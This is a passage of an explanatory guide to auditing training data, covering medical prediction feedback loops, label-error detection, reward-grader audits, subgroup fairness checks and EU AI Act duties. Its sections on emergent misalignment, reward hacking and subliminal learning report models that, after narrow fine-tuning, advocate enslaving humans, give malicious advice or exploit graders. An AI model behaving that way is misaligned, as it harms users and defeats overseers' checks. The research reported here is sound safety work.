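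A model can also look inaccurate because it helps. When it warns of septic shock and doctors prevent it, the warning counts as a false alarm. A hospital that watches only accuracy might then switch off a model that was saving lives. Van Amsterdam and colleagues show that, in their simple setting, interpreting a change in AUC requires knowing the old treatment policy. When a model reserves treatment for patients with good prospects, a rise in AUC means harm if everyone was treated before and benefit if nobody was.

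Their proofs assume one yes-or-no feature and an old policy that treated everyone or no one. Their simulations produced harmful models whose AUC rose, in some cases by more than 0.1, without extreme treatment effects. The work shows that the problem can occur, but they used no patient data, so it does not show how many hospitals are affected. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of predictions that alter what they predict, reports that medical researchers have observed self-fulfilling prophecies in decisions about resuscitation.

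A prediction can spoil the data even when it harms nobody. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* distinguishes prophecies that change the outcome from those that change only how it comes about. If doctors withdraw treatment from a patient who would have died anyway, the record looks the same as if treatment would have saved the patient. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less statistical weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced. This would slow the feedback loop but leave less data to learn from. The model would also rely more on patients whom doctors treated despite a bad prognosis, and doctors presumably had reasons for choosing them.

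### Insecure code and broad misbehaviour

In the cases above, a careful person could have identified the misleading pattern in advance. But experiments on *fine-tuning* language models produced a result that surprised the researchers. Fine-tuning is the further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset, usually to teach it a particular task.

In February 2025, Betley, Tan and colleagues reported in *Emergent Misalignment* that they had fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained an undisclosed security flaw. The resulting model wrote insecure code more than 80 percent of the time on held-out requests. It also began to misbehave in conversations unrelated to programming, saying that AI should enslave humans and giving users malicious advice. On eight open-ended questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, 20 percent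 of its answers were misaligned (harmful or hostile in ways its developers did not intend), compared with none of the original GPT-4o's.

The researchers fine-tuned the insecure model ten times and each control model six times, with different random seeds. Control models trained on secure code stayed well behaved. So did those trained on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for instance to teach a class on security. The flawed code alone therefore can't explain the effect. Betley and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on the intent the examples imply. An assistant that slips flaws into a trusting user's program is behaving maliciously, so on their account the model learned something about malice as well as about code.

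The results have since appeared in *Nature* as *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026), which reports a rate of about 50 percent for the newer GPT-4.1. The researchers also produced the effect with a dataset containing only number sequences. A model instructed to be evil had generated the sequences, which often included numbers like 666. The effect was strongest when the test questions had the same format as the training data. Stopping training early does not easily prevent the misbehaviour, because the misbehaviour and the coding skill do not develop in separate stages.

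Companies fine-tune models on narrow and unpleasant tasks for good reasons, such as testing their own security, though nobody would fine-tune an ordinary assistant on sabotaged code. In its experiment on reward hacking, Anthropic found similar behaviour after training on real programming tasks.

Researchers still disagree about the cause. One group of studies has found patterns of internal activity that look like a "toxic persona". Fine-tuning strengthens these patterns, which then affect unrelated conversations. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute this. They measured how close various questions were to the fine-tuning data in the model's internal representations before fine-tuning. The closer a question was, the worse the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset.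 Rewriting the same training content in a different format, such as turning medical advice into code, cut the effect by about half on average. On this view, the misbehaviour spreads as any learned behaviour does, most strongly to similar cases. The correlation somewhat overstates the relationship, since it comes from the best-performing layer of each model and from averages over groups of up to 20 questions. But Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning could predict how well it behaved afterwards.

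It is also unclear how common the effect is. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a replication attempt that found consistent misalignment in only 2 of 12 openly available models, mostly at the largest sizes. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced the effect but found it highly sensitive to superficial features of the data. Earlier work had reported that a little good data quickly reverses the damage, but most of that rapid recovery disappeared when they controlled for reply length. The measurements are also unreliable because another language model usually grades the answers, and *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that scores for identical answers shift substantially with the choice of judge or threshold. The difference between 20 percent and zero in the original experiment is too large to dismiss on these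 grounds, but the 20 percent figure is not a reliable estimate for other models.

A further experiment suggests that the problem can be hard to catch by reading the data. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the insecure code and had the resulting model generate sequences of numbers. They removed every sequence containing any of 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911, but training another model on the remaining sequences could still make it misaligned.

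## What can an audit of the training data catch?

The Pittsburgh records were correct, so checking them for mistakes could not have revealed the asthma problem. An audit therefore has to examine how the data was produced and where people will use the model, as well as whether the entries are correct. The five steps below cover this, and a team can complete them before training the model it intends to use.

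Several of the measurements come from one unusually thorough audit of RVL-CDIP, a collection of 400,000 scanned pages, each labelled as one of 16 types of document, such as letter, memo or invoice. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) reports that seven student volunteers checked every page over about two years. Labelling a memo as a letter does no harm, but a complete check shows what less thorough checks would have missed.

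### Step 1: Write down what each label records

The auditor writes one line for each label, stating what it records, who produced it and under which treatment policy. For the pneumonia data, the line might read: "Death in hospital within 60 days, recorded by the hospital, for patients whose doctors had admitted them and treated them as they saw fit." The result is bad if the line does not fit the decision the model will support, or if nobody can complete it.

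An auditor also needs to ask which patients the doctors treated differently, because the other four steps can miss the asthma problem. Someone who knew the wards could have answered that asthmatics went straight to intensive care.

Finding out what a model predicts can take some work. In the *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, Obermeyer and colleagues imagine an auditor who asks the head of a health team what its "risk engine" predicts. The head answers "risk", and the auditor has to read the developer's promotional material to learn that the model predicts next year's spending. Obermeyer and colleagues warn that no basic check will reveal a wrong target, so a person has to state the ideal target and compare the label with it.

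RVL-CDIP fails this step because the dataset's creators never published definitions of its 16 categories. Its pages became public through lawsuits against American tobacco companies. Larson and Leach had to write their own definitions before anyone could judge whether a label was wrong. By those definitions, 31 percent of the pages labelled as letters were mislabelled. Of the pages in that category that the reviewers relabelled, 84 percent were memos.

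### Step 2: Compare the training population with the population in use

The auditor compares the people or cases in the training data with those the model will be used on, by age, sex, place, date, equipment and anything else on record. The auditor can also mix the two sets of records and train a classifier to predict which set each record came from. An AUC near 0.5 means the classifier cannot tell the two sets apart. A high AUC means the sets differ, and the features the classifier relies on show where.

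An audit can catch a problem by finding a kind of case that is common in use but rare or absent in the training data. For the pneumonia models, that would have been every patient whom doctors had sent home.

The comparison shows a team where to test, but the team has to run the test to learn how much a difference matters. Almost every page in RVL-CDIP is a scan of paper from before 2006, and all the pages concern one industry. Larson and Leach tested models on 1,002 documents of the same types from other sources, mostly newer and created on a computer. Models that used only the page image lost up to 28 percentage points of accuracy, while models that used only the text lost 3 or 4.

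### Step 3: Estimate how many labels are wrong

The simplest method is to have people recheck a random sample of the labels. Before the full review of RVL-CDIP, Larson and colleagues checked 1,000 training pages from each category. They estimated an error rate only 0.7 percentage points below the 10.45 percent that the full review found in the training data. A sample is therefore usually enough to estimate the rate, but it doesn't identify which of the unchecked labels are wrong.

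The label error rate is too high if it is close to or larger than the differences the team cares about. The best published model for RVL-CDIP disagrees with only 1.2 percent of the labels. Since about 10.5 percent of the labels are wrong, the model must have learned to reproduce most of the errors.

*Confident learning* is a way of finding suspect labels without rereading everything. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, start by splitting the data into four parts. They train a model on three parts, have it predict the fourth, and repeat this until every record has a prediction from a model that never saw it. Each class *j* then gets a threshold, which is the average probability that the model gives to *j* among records labelled *j*:

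*t*ⱼ = (1/*n*ⱼ) × Σ *p*(*j* | *x*), summed over the *n*ⱼ records labelled *j*

The method assigns a record to a class if the record's probability for that class reaches the class's threshold. If several classes qualify, the method assigns the record to the one with the highest probability. A record is a suspected error if its assigned class differs from its label.

In an invented example with eight pages, the four labelled as letters have an average letter probability of (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.7 + 0.2) / 4 = 0.65. The four labelled as memos have an average memo probability of (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.6 + 0.4) / 4 = 0.70.

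| Page | Label | Probability of letter | Probability of memo | Threshold reached | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Letter | 0.9 | 0.1 | Letter | Label stands |
| 2 | Letter | 0.8 | 0.2 | Letter | Label stands |
| 3 | Letter | 0.7 | 0.3 | Letter | Label stands |
| 4 | Letter | 0.2 | 0.8 | Memo | Suspected error |
| 5 | Memo | 0.1 | 0.9 | Memo | Label stands |
| 6 | Memo | 0.1 | 0.9 | Memo | Label stands |
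| 7 | Memo | 0.4 | 0.6 | Neither | Not counted |
| 8 | Memo | 0.6 | 0.4 | Neither | Not counted |

The model gives page 8 a 0.6 probability of being a letter, which is below the threshold of 0.65, so the method does not flag it. The threshold makes the method less sensitive to a model that is generally overconfident about one class. To estimate the error rate, the method scales the counts up to the number of pages with each label. One in four letters is suspect and none of the counted memos is, so the estimated error rate is one in eight pages, or 12.5 percent.

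How well this works depends on the errors. Northcutt and colleagues deliberately changed 20 or 40 percent of the labels in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. The method found 84 to 91 percent of the changed labels, and 67 to 78 percent of the labels it flagged were wrong. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) reports better results on several sets of labels with known errors. In its main comparison, 92 to 97 percent of the flagged labels were wrong, and the estimated error rate was 70 to 101 percent of the true rate.

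Results are more mixed when nobody has planted the errors. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, applied the method to ten widely used test sets and checked flagged items by having five people review each one. On average, reviewers confirmed 51 percent of the flags. They confirmed 82 out of 93 for a set of newsgroup posts but only 54 out of 275 for the original CIFAR-10 test images, few of which had wrong labels. On average, at least 3.3 percent of the labels in the ten sets were wrong. The true share could be higher because nobody checked the items that the method had not flagged.

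Some of the false alarms were correctly labelled but unusual, such as a photograph of the view from a cockpit labelled as an aeroplane. Deleting everything the method flags would remove these examples, and sometimes the few examples of a small group of people. Relabelling is safer, but it can leave errors in place or add new ones, according to *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (2025).

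Confident learning could not have replaced the full review of RVL-CDIP. Larson and Leach explain that the errors were common and systematic, so a model trained on the labels learned the errors and gave the wrong labels high probabilities. Confident learning would also miss the problem with using spending as the label in the care-management data, because it looks for labels that are inconsistent with the rest, and every spending figure there could be exact.

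Confident learning is also unsuitable for outcomes that depend heavily on chance, such as death. If one patient in ten has asthma and asthma is the only feature, a model trained on the invented figures from the previous section gives asthmatics a 93.75 percent chance of survival, and the threshold for "survived" is about 89 percent. Confident learning would flag every asthmatic who died as a probable recording error. It would also flag every patient without asthma who lived. Deleting the flagged records would remove the only direct evidence in the data that asthmatics can die of pneumonia.

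### Step 4: Find out what the gaps mean

In the larger pneumonia dataset, 91 percent of patients had a heart rate recorded as 0. Caruana and colleagues found that 0 meant staff had either not measured the heart rate or assumed it was normal. They also found no recorded values between 40 and 120, apparently because the hospitals had treated that range as normal and entered 0.

A strange heart rate curve in a readable model revealed a problem in the data, but a simple count of the values would have shown it before training. An auditor should look for impossible values, a large number of records at one value, and empty ranges where there should be many records. It is also a bad sign if values are missing more often for one group of people, or for people who had the outcome.

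Mistaking such a code for a measurement can cause serious errors. If the recorded heart rates averaged 130 beats a minute (an invented figure), the whole column would average about 12, and a program that filled later gaps with the column average would enter 12. In a hospital whose monitors record every heart rate, the model would also receive mostly values between 40 and 120, a range in which the training data had no examples.

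Missing values can be informative too. Most patients also had a 0 for blood urea nitrogen, a test of kidney function, and the model gave them a lower risk. Caruana and colleagues suggest that doctors tend not to order the test for patients who look healthy. The usual fix is to add a yes-or-no feature for whether the patient had the test, so that the model no longer treats 0 as a very low result. But that feature still reflects the doctors' judgement, and it will distort the model's predictions if the hospital starts testing everyone.

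Image datasets can have missing values as well. RVL-CDIP contains hundreds of copies of a placeholder page for images that are not available online, and most are labelled "advertisement". Larson and Leach trained 45 classifiers on the original labels, and all 45 classified every such page in the test set as an advertisement.

### Step 5: Train a model on inputs that should carry no signal

An auditor can train a model only on something that should have no bearing on the answer, such as the file name, the border of an image or the order of the records. If the model does better than chance, the data contain a possible shortcut.

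About 92 percent of the pages in the RVL-CDIP dataset have identification codes that the parties to the tobacco lawsuits stamped on their documents. The codes have nothing to do with a page's document type, but a classifier that saw only features of the codes identified the type 69 percent of the time. Guessing among the 16 equally common types would succeed 6.25 percent of the time. A classifier that used only the file names, which contain the same numbers, reached 68.8 percent. Among handwritten pages, 99.9 percent of the codes began with a 5. One possible reason for these patterns is that companies kept similar documents in the same files and numbered them together.

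Such a result shows that a shortcut exists, but not that a model trained on the whole page uses it. Larson and Leach tested this by erasing the codes, and a leading model's accuracy fell by 11 percentage points.

For hospital records, a good version of this test would discard the measurements' values and keep only which measurements were recorded. If that pattern alone predicts death, the model can learn from the doctors' suspicions. The test covers only the inputs that the auditor thinks to try.

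An audit can also find records that appear in both the training data and the held-out data. About 35 percent of the test pages in RVL-CDIP had a duplicate or near-duplicate in the training set, so a good test score partly measured memorization.

These defects were hard to detect from the headline accuracy. When Larson and Leach repaired them all at once and retrained 13 models, the scores rose by only 0.9 to 2.9 percentage points. Presumably some defects, such as the duplicates, had raised the scores and others had lowered them.

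### Datasheets and checklists

A team needs somewhere to record what it finds. Timnit Gebru, one of the two researchers behind *Gender Shades*, and her colleagues proposed a standard form in *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018), modelled on the sheets that come with electronic components. According to *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), the form has more than fifty questions, covering why and how people made the dataset, what it contains, how they processed it, and what others should use it for. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) lists some of them:

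- Who created the dataset, and who paid for it?
- Does it contain every possible case or only a sample?
- Does it identify groups of people, for example by gender or race?
- Did the information come from the people themselves or from someone else?

A datasheet is also the natural place to explain codes like the heart rate of 0. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends recording how a team filled in missing values and what the filled cells mean.

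A datasheet for the Pittsburgh data could have answered all four questions above without mentioning intensive care. *Datasheets for Datasets* says that a datasheet is not meant to prove construct validity, though it may contain enough information to show that validity is lacking.

Auditors can use a checklist to ask more specific questions. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* (Wang, Landers and colleagues, 2022) provides 11 questions for finding six sources of bias in medical models. One is whether the prediction target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs. Others are whether some groups are more likely to have missing values, and whether staff might interpret the same prediction differently for different patients.

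In a pilot, researchers tried the checklist on four models that predict which patients will return to hospital within 30 days. All four predict use of hospital care, which is a poor proxy for need, and none of the validation studies the researchers found had compared Black patients with White patients. These findings are useful, but they came from reading documents and published studies. The researchers did not measure whether the models treat any group worse, or whether anyone improved a model because of the checklist.

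There is better evidence that these forms are popular than that they change results. *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements* (2025) reports that datasheets and model cards, a similar form for finished models, have each been cited more than 2,000 times, and that model cards are used on Hugging Face. A more convincing test would be to give the forms to some teams but not others and compare the models they build. Full datasheets can also take too many resources to complete, so *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* provides them for only three popular datasets and uses a much shorter form for the rest.

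### Auditing a reward

An agent that learns from rewards may have no labels to check. Its grader, the program or person that awards the score, replaces the labels, and its practice environments replace the records. An auditor can still ask what the grader measures, who wrote it and whether the practice tasks resemble the real ones.

The auditor replaces the estimate of label errors with two further checks. The auditor submits solutions known to be good, to see whether the grader rejects any, and then bad ones, such as an empty answer or a program that exits early with a success code, to see whether it accepts any. For human ratings, a version of step 5 would train a model only on the lengths of the two replies. If length alone predicts which reply people chose, a chat model can raise its reward by padding its replies.

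Competent people write faulty graders. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems that AI developers have widely used to compare models. Each problem comes with tests that check whether a solution works. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. It found that at least 59.4 percent of them (about 82 problems, or at least 16 percent of the whole set) had flawed tests that reject correct solutions. The 59.4 percent figure applies only to the problems OpenAI picked. Auditing problems that models fail helps find tests that are too strict, but tests that are too lenient would be among the problems that models pass. OpenAI also found faulty graders when it audited a second coding benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, the same year.

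Both are benchmarks for measuring models, so the audits do not show how common such faults are in training. If training used the same tests to assign reward, though, an agent would get no reward for a correct solution that failed them, and would learn to guess what the tests check for.

A reward also needs more than one audit, because an agent keeps searching for new ways to score, whereas the labels in a finished dataset don't change. OpenAI's models had been exploiting an internal system, and within days of a repair they found another way into it, so an audit from before the repair would already have been out of date.

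### Traits that nobody can see in the data

Training data increasingly include text written by other models, and such text can pass on a trait without mentioning it. Researchers named this effect *subliminal learning* in 2025. They told a "teacher" model to love a certain animal, had it continue sequences of random numbers, and filtered out everything except numbers in the right format. When they fine-tuned a "student" model on what remained, it sometimes started naming that animal as its favourite. The misaligned model in the previous section, which passed on its behaviour through numbers, is a more worrying case of the same effect.

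An auditor who read every sequence would see only numbers. Steps 2 to 5 would not help much, since the numbers contain no wrong labels or strange gaps. Only the question in step 1 about who produced the data might raise suspicion, if it came from a model with known faults.

The effect is fragile, however. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied it in openly available models. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that reduces computation by leaving the original parameters unchanged and training a small addition to them, whose size depends on a setting called the rank. In one experiment, the student mentioned wolves in 8.9 percent of its answers before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, it mentioned them in 50.4 percent at rank 32 but only 10.3 percent at rank 512. When the researchers adjusted all the parameters instead, the effect disappeared.

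The effect also depended on the *system prompt*, the instructions a model receives before a conversation. One student was fine-tuned with a system prompt that called it ChatGPT. It mentioned wolves in 97.9 percent of answers when tested with the same prompt, 13.0 percent with no system prompt, and 0.9 percent with one that called it Qwen.

Nief and colleagues conclude that this is an unreliable way for traits to spread. That makes accidental spread less worrying, but a tester could still miss a trait, because a student model that mentioned wolves almost every time under one prompt showed nothing unusual under another. They could not examine the original results with OpenAI's models in the same way, because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

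### What European law will require

Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act will make parts of this audit compulsory for "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, lending and medicine. Developers will have to keep track of where their data came from, why the data were first collected, how they were labelled and cleaned, and what the developers assume they measure. Developers must also identify gaps in the data and look for biases that could endanger health or safety or lead to discrimination, especially where a system's outputs influence its later inputs.

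Article 10 requires the data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for the system's purpose. The data must also suit the setting where people will use the system. The article sets no maximum error rate and does not prescribe a method such as confident learning. It does not name treatment policies either, though a careful developer would have to consider them when stating what the data measure.

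These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

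## What can checking outcomes by subgroup catch?

Besides auditing its data before training, a team can run a *subgroup check* on the trained model, measuring the results separately for each group of people or kind of case. An average can hide a group for whom the model does badly, as the overall accuracy of the face classifiers in *Gender Shades* did.

A subgroup check is good at finding groups for whom a model predicts its label badly. It can reveal that the label itself is wrong only if the team also uses a second measure of the outcome. A standard check on held-out data misses the asthma problem.

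### Running the check

The team starts by choosing which groups to compare. The *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, by Obermeyer and colleagues, recommends including legally protected groups, then asking a wide range of people which other groups the model might serve badly, such as rural patients or people who don't speak English. Overlaps between groups matter too, since a model can do well for women and for Black patients on average but badly for Black women. An organisation that has not recorded race can estimate it from surnames and addresses. These estimates are good enough for comparing groups but riskier for classifying individuals.

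The team then picks an outcome, which should be as close as possible to the ideal target, and a measure. Four measures are common for a model that flags people as likely to have some outcome:

- **Sensitivity:** the share of people with the outcome whom the model flags. The people it misses are false negatives.
- **False-positive rate:** the share of people without the outcome whom the model flags.
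- **Predictive value:** the share of flagged people who have the outcome.
- **Calibration:** the agreement between predicted risk and the observed rate. Of the people given a risk of 10 percent, about 10 percent should have the outcome.

The right measure depends on the decision. In emergency triage, quickly assessing someone who turns out to be fine does little harm, while missing an emergency can be fatal, so Obermeyer and colleagues recommend paying particular attention to sensitivity. In a care-management programme, places are scarce and a patient who gets one unnecessarily takes it from somebody else, so they care most about calibration.

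Every rate also needs a margin of error. For an error rate *p* measured on *n* cases, the usual 95 percent margin is

±1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

An error rate of 10 percent has a margin of error of about ±8 percentage points with 50 cases and ±0.8 with 5,000. Suppose a model gets 18 percent of cases wrong in a group of 50 and 10 percent wrong in a group of 5,000. The difference is 8 points with a margin of error of about 11, so it could easily be chance. The team needs more data to tell whether it is real.

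The precision of a rate depends on the number of people it is calculated from. Sensitivity is calculated only from people who have the outcome, so if 5 percent of a group of 1,000 have it, the estimate is based on 50 people. Comparing many groups also risks false alarms. A team that makes 20 comparisons and treats every difference outside its 95 percent margin as real should expect about one false alarm, even if the model works equally well for everyone.

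### Plotting the right outcome

Obermeyer and colleagues recommend a chart that checks calibration against the ideal target:

1. Rank people by the model's score and divide them into equal bins, such as percentiles, along the horizontal axis.
2. In each bin, calculate the average of the ideal target separately for each group, using the best measure available.
3. Plot these averages on the vertical axis with their margins of error, so that each group has its own line.
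4. If the picture is unclear, test the difference at the score that triggers the decision. If the top 2 percent of patients get extra help, compare the groups within that 2 percent.

When average health needs are plotted against score, with a line for each group, the lines coincide if people with the same score have the same needs on average. In the plot of chronic conditions against care-management scores, the line for Black patients is clearly higher, so they have to be sicker on average to get the same score.

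The same chart shows no gap between Black and White patients if the vertical axis is cost, which is what the model predicted. Suppose a health system spends $1,000 a year per chronic condition on White patients and $800 on Black patients (invented figures). Patients with a predicted cost of $4,000 then cost $4,000 whatever their race, so the two lines coincide. But at that score, White patients have four conditions and Black patients have five.

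Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023), in *Designing Equitable Algorithms*, found the same problem in diabetes, where the truth is easier to measure. They used a national American health survey of about 18,000 adults from 2011 to 2018, which included a blood test for everyone and so could reveal diabetes that no doctor had diagnosed. They trained a model to predict whether a doctor had ever diagnosed a person with diabetes, based on age, race or ethnicity, and body mass index (BMI).

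A model like this can be well calibrated for diagnoses in every group. But measured against a label that also counted the blood tests, it underestimated the risk for everyone, most severely for Black, Asian and Hispanic people. The likely reason is unequal access to doctors.

The blood test is a better measure than the count of chronic conditions because it doesn't depend on who goes to the doctor. Few organisations have such data, but some can collect it. One organisation that worked with Obermeyer and colleagues planned to send home blood-sugar tests to patients a model rated as high-risk who had never been tested. That should find undiagnosed diabetes, but to check the model, the organisation would also have to test some people with low scores.

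Making a model predict its label more accurately for each group can create a gap between groups in the true outcome. *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias* (Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl, 2024) defines a label as biased if the best possible prediction of it for each group is miscalibrated for the true outcome. A team that closes a gap in the cost chart by fitting a separate model to each group may therefore open a gap in health. Checking a second measure helps. If that measure depends only on the true outcome and not on the person's group, a gap on its chart means that there is also a gap in the true outcome. The absence of a gap is weaker evidence, because noise in the measure could be hiding one.

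### Why held-out patients confirm the asthma error

A better record of the outcome would not have helped in the pneumonia study, because the hospitals had recorded the deaths correctly.

With the invented figures used earlier, a model predicts that 6.25 percent of asthmatics will die. The asthmatics in the test set had the same intensive care as those in the training data, so about 6.25 percent of them died too. A team that checks calibration will pass the model, because its predictions match the outcomes for both asthmatics and other patients, at 11.3 percent for the latter. A larger test set would make the team more confident in a figure that is wrong for the decision. The margin of error would shrink from ±1.5 percentage points with 1,000 asthmatics to ±0.15 with 100,000.

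Splitting the results by treatment could expose the error. Of 1,000 held-out asthmatics, 50 would have received ordinary care, and 15 of them (30 percent) would have died. The margin of error is about ±13 points, and 6.25 percent is far outside it. This works only if the records include treatment, somebody thinks to divide patients that way, and doctors did not reserve ordinary care for mild cases.

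A clinician reading the results might catch the error by noticing the asthmatics' suspiciously low death rate. A report that lists only each group's prediction errors would omit that rate, so the team should include the observed death rates beside them.

The third source of evidence is outcomes under the new policy. The same calibration check would fail on those outcomes, but only after patients had died for lack of intensive care.

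*Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) shows that when the data do not represent the people a model is for, comparing subgroups may be invalid unless the analyst makes explicit assumptions about how the data were selected.

A team sometimes cannot calculate the measure it wants because it sees outcomes for only some people. A bank, for example, does not know which rejected applicants would have repaid their loans. This is called the selective labels problem. *Testing discrimination in practice*, a chapter of the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, notes that the bank could approve some applicants regardless of the model's prediction, but that such experiments raise ethical concerns and are rare. Comparing subgroups is much easier when a model automates a judgement that people can make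 about every case, such as whether an online comment is harassment.

### Why the measures cannot all be equal

Even with perfect records, a model usually cannot perform equally well for two groups on every measure, because the groups differ in their *base rate*, the share of a group that has the outcome. Suppose a model has the same sensitivity (60 percent) and the same predictive value (50 percent) in two groups of 1,000 people with different base rates.

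| | Base rate 10% | Base rate 20% |
|---|---|---|
| People with the outcome | 100 | 200 |
| Correctly flagged | 60 | 120 |
| People without the outcome | 900 | 800 |
| Wrongly flagged | 60 | 120 |
| False-positive rate | 6.7% | 15% |

With a predictive value of 50 percent, there must be one wrong flag for every correct one. The second group has twice as many correct flags, so it has twice as many wrong ones, and they fall on a smaller number of people. In general,

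false-positive rate = *b* / (1 − *b*) × (1 − *v*) / *v* × *s*

where *b* is the base rate, *v* the predictive value and *s* the sensitivity. If *v* and *s* are the same in both groups but *b* differs, the false-positive rates must differ, unless the model never raises a false alarm.

The designers can choose which measure to leave unequal. With a good enough model, they could lower the second group's false-positive rate to 6.7 percent and keep its sensitivity at 60 percent. The predictive value in that group would then rise to about 69 percent, so people flagged in that group would be at higher risk than people flagged in the first.

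*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) cites proofs of a similar conflict for risk scores and illustrates it with weather forecasts. A year in advance, a forecaster gives each of ten winter days an 80 percent chance of rain in city A and a 20 percent chance in city B. It then rains on eight of the days in A and two in B, so the forecasts are perfectly calibrated. But if people treat any forecast above 50 percent as a warning, both dry days in A get false alarms and none of the eight dry days in B do. The mayor of A might complain about the lost tourists, but nobody could have known a year ahead which days would be dry.

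In real data, differences in base rates and actual faults in the model occur together. Wang, Weiner and colleagues (2024) examined 10.6 million hospital discharges in Maryland and Florida in *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models*. Black patients had a higher rate of unplanned readmission than White patients in both Maryland (12.8 versus 11.1 percent) and Florida (17.1 versus 13.9 percent). In both states, the models had a higher false-negative rate for White patients and a higher false-positive rate for Black patients.

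The models look biased against White patients if the concern is patients missing out on help, and against Black patients if the concern is false alarms, although a false alarm here might just mean extra support after leaving hospital. Differences in base rates can't fully explain these results. The LACE index, a widely used score, overestimated readmission rates in Maryland by nearly 6 points for Black patients (predicting 18.6 percent) and by less than 2 points for White patients (predicting 12.9 percent).

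The pattern also varied with the hospital and its mix of patients, so a hospital can't rely on a check done elsewhere. Wang and colleagues conclude that such measures are useful for routinely detecting unequal performance, but not for identifying its cause or choosing a policy. The gaps could reflect differences in how people get care as well as faults in the models.

### Which measure should decide?

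Chohlas-Wood and colleagues argue for calibration, because equalizing error rates can harm people in every group. In their diabetes example, screening is worthwhile for anyone whose risk is above 1.5 percent. With an accurate model and that threshold, screening would miss 1.7 percent of White patients who have diabetes and less than 0.1 percent of Asian patients who have it. To make both rates 0.7 percent, doctors would have to screen White patients with a risk above 0.9 percent but Asian patients only above 2.5 percent. A White patient with a 1 percent risk would then have an unnecessary test, and an Asian patient with a 2 percent risk would go without a useful one.

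Their own remedy is also controversial, because the model needs to know a patient's race or ethnicity to be calibrated. When they left this out, people with an estimated risk of 1 percent had an actual diabetes rate of about 0.5 percent if White and 1.6 percent if Asian. Nearly 14 percent of Asian patients would have missed a screening that was expected to benefit them. The researchers accept that using race could encourage false beliefs about innate differences, and that some people think it is wrong whatever the health benefits.

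The case for comparing error rates is strongest when the task should be equally hard for everyone. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues agree that error rates are useful for auditing speech transcription software, and they cite a study in which leading systems made twice as many errors with Black speakers as with White speakers. *Testing discrimination in practice* defends error rates more broadly, as a crude test that still captures some moral intuitions. A calibration check takes differences in risk between groups as given, but the paper argues that tests such as error rate comparisons can prompt people to ask why those differences are so large.

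Pfohl and colleagues show that even the best possible model would usually perform differently across groups, so unequal performance is weak evidence of unfairness. As a partial solution, they suggest first adjusting for the mix of cases. If one group is older, for example, the analyst gives older people more weight in the whole population until its ages match the group's, then compares the group with that weighted population. If the gap disappears, the difference in ages accounts for it.

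A test of this adjustment used American census data, with groups defined by race and ethnicity. For a model that predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000, people's recorded features accounted for much of the difference in performance between groups. For a model that predicted enrolment in public health insurance, the features generally did not account for the difference, and adding race and ethnicity improved the predictions for nearly every group. But the adjustment can hide a real fault. If a model does badly for older people because its training data included too few of them, it would do equally badly for older people in both populations, so the comparison would show no gap.

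Calibration against the ideal target is the better default when help is scarce, because it directs help to the people who need it. When a missed case is much worse than a false alarm, sensitivity should count for more. The remaining choices depend on people's values, which can't be derived from statistics. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues asked 144 Americans how an imaginary city should spend its budget for free rides to court, where missing a hearing can lead to jail. Black residents lived farther away, so their rides cost more. The most efficient spending would get 730 more people to court, with about 30 percent of the rides going to Black residents. Splitting the rides equally would reduce the 730 to 710. Only 19 percent of respondents chose the most efficient option.

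### Groups that nobody named

Checking outcomes by subgroup assumes that the team knows which groups to compare. In medical imaging, researchers usually divide the results by attributes already in the records. Laleh Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues did this for chest X-rays, and reported in *Nature Medicine* in 2021 that AI models missed disease more often in patients from under-served groups. But a model can also fail on a kind of case that the records don't distinguish.

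*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) calls this *hidden stratification*. Its main example is pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, which doctors often treat by inserting a tube called a chest drain. The team examined a neural network trained on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewing the network's mistakes noticed that many of the missed cases had no drain. He then labelled every pneumothorax case in the test set by whether the patient had a drain.

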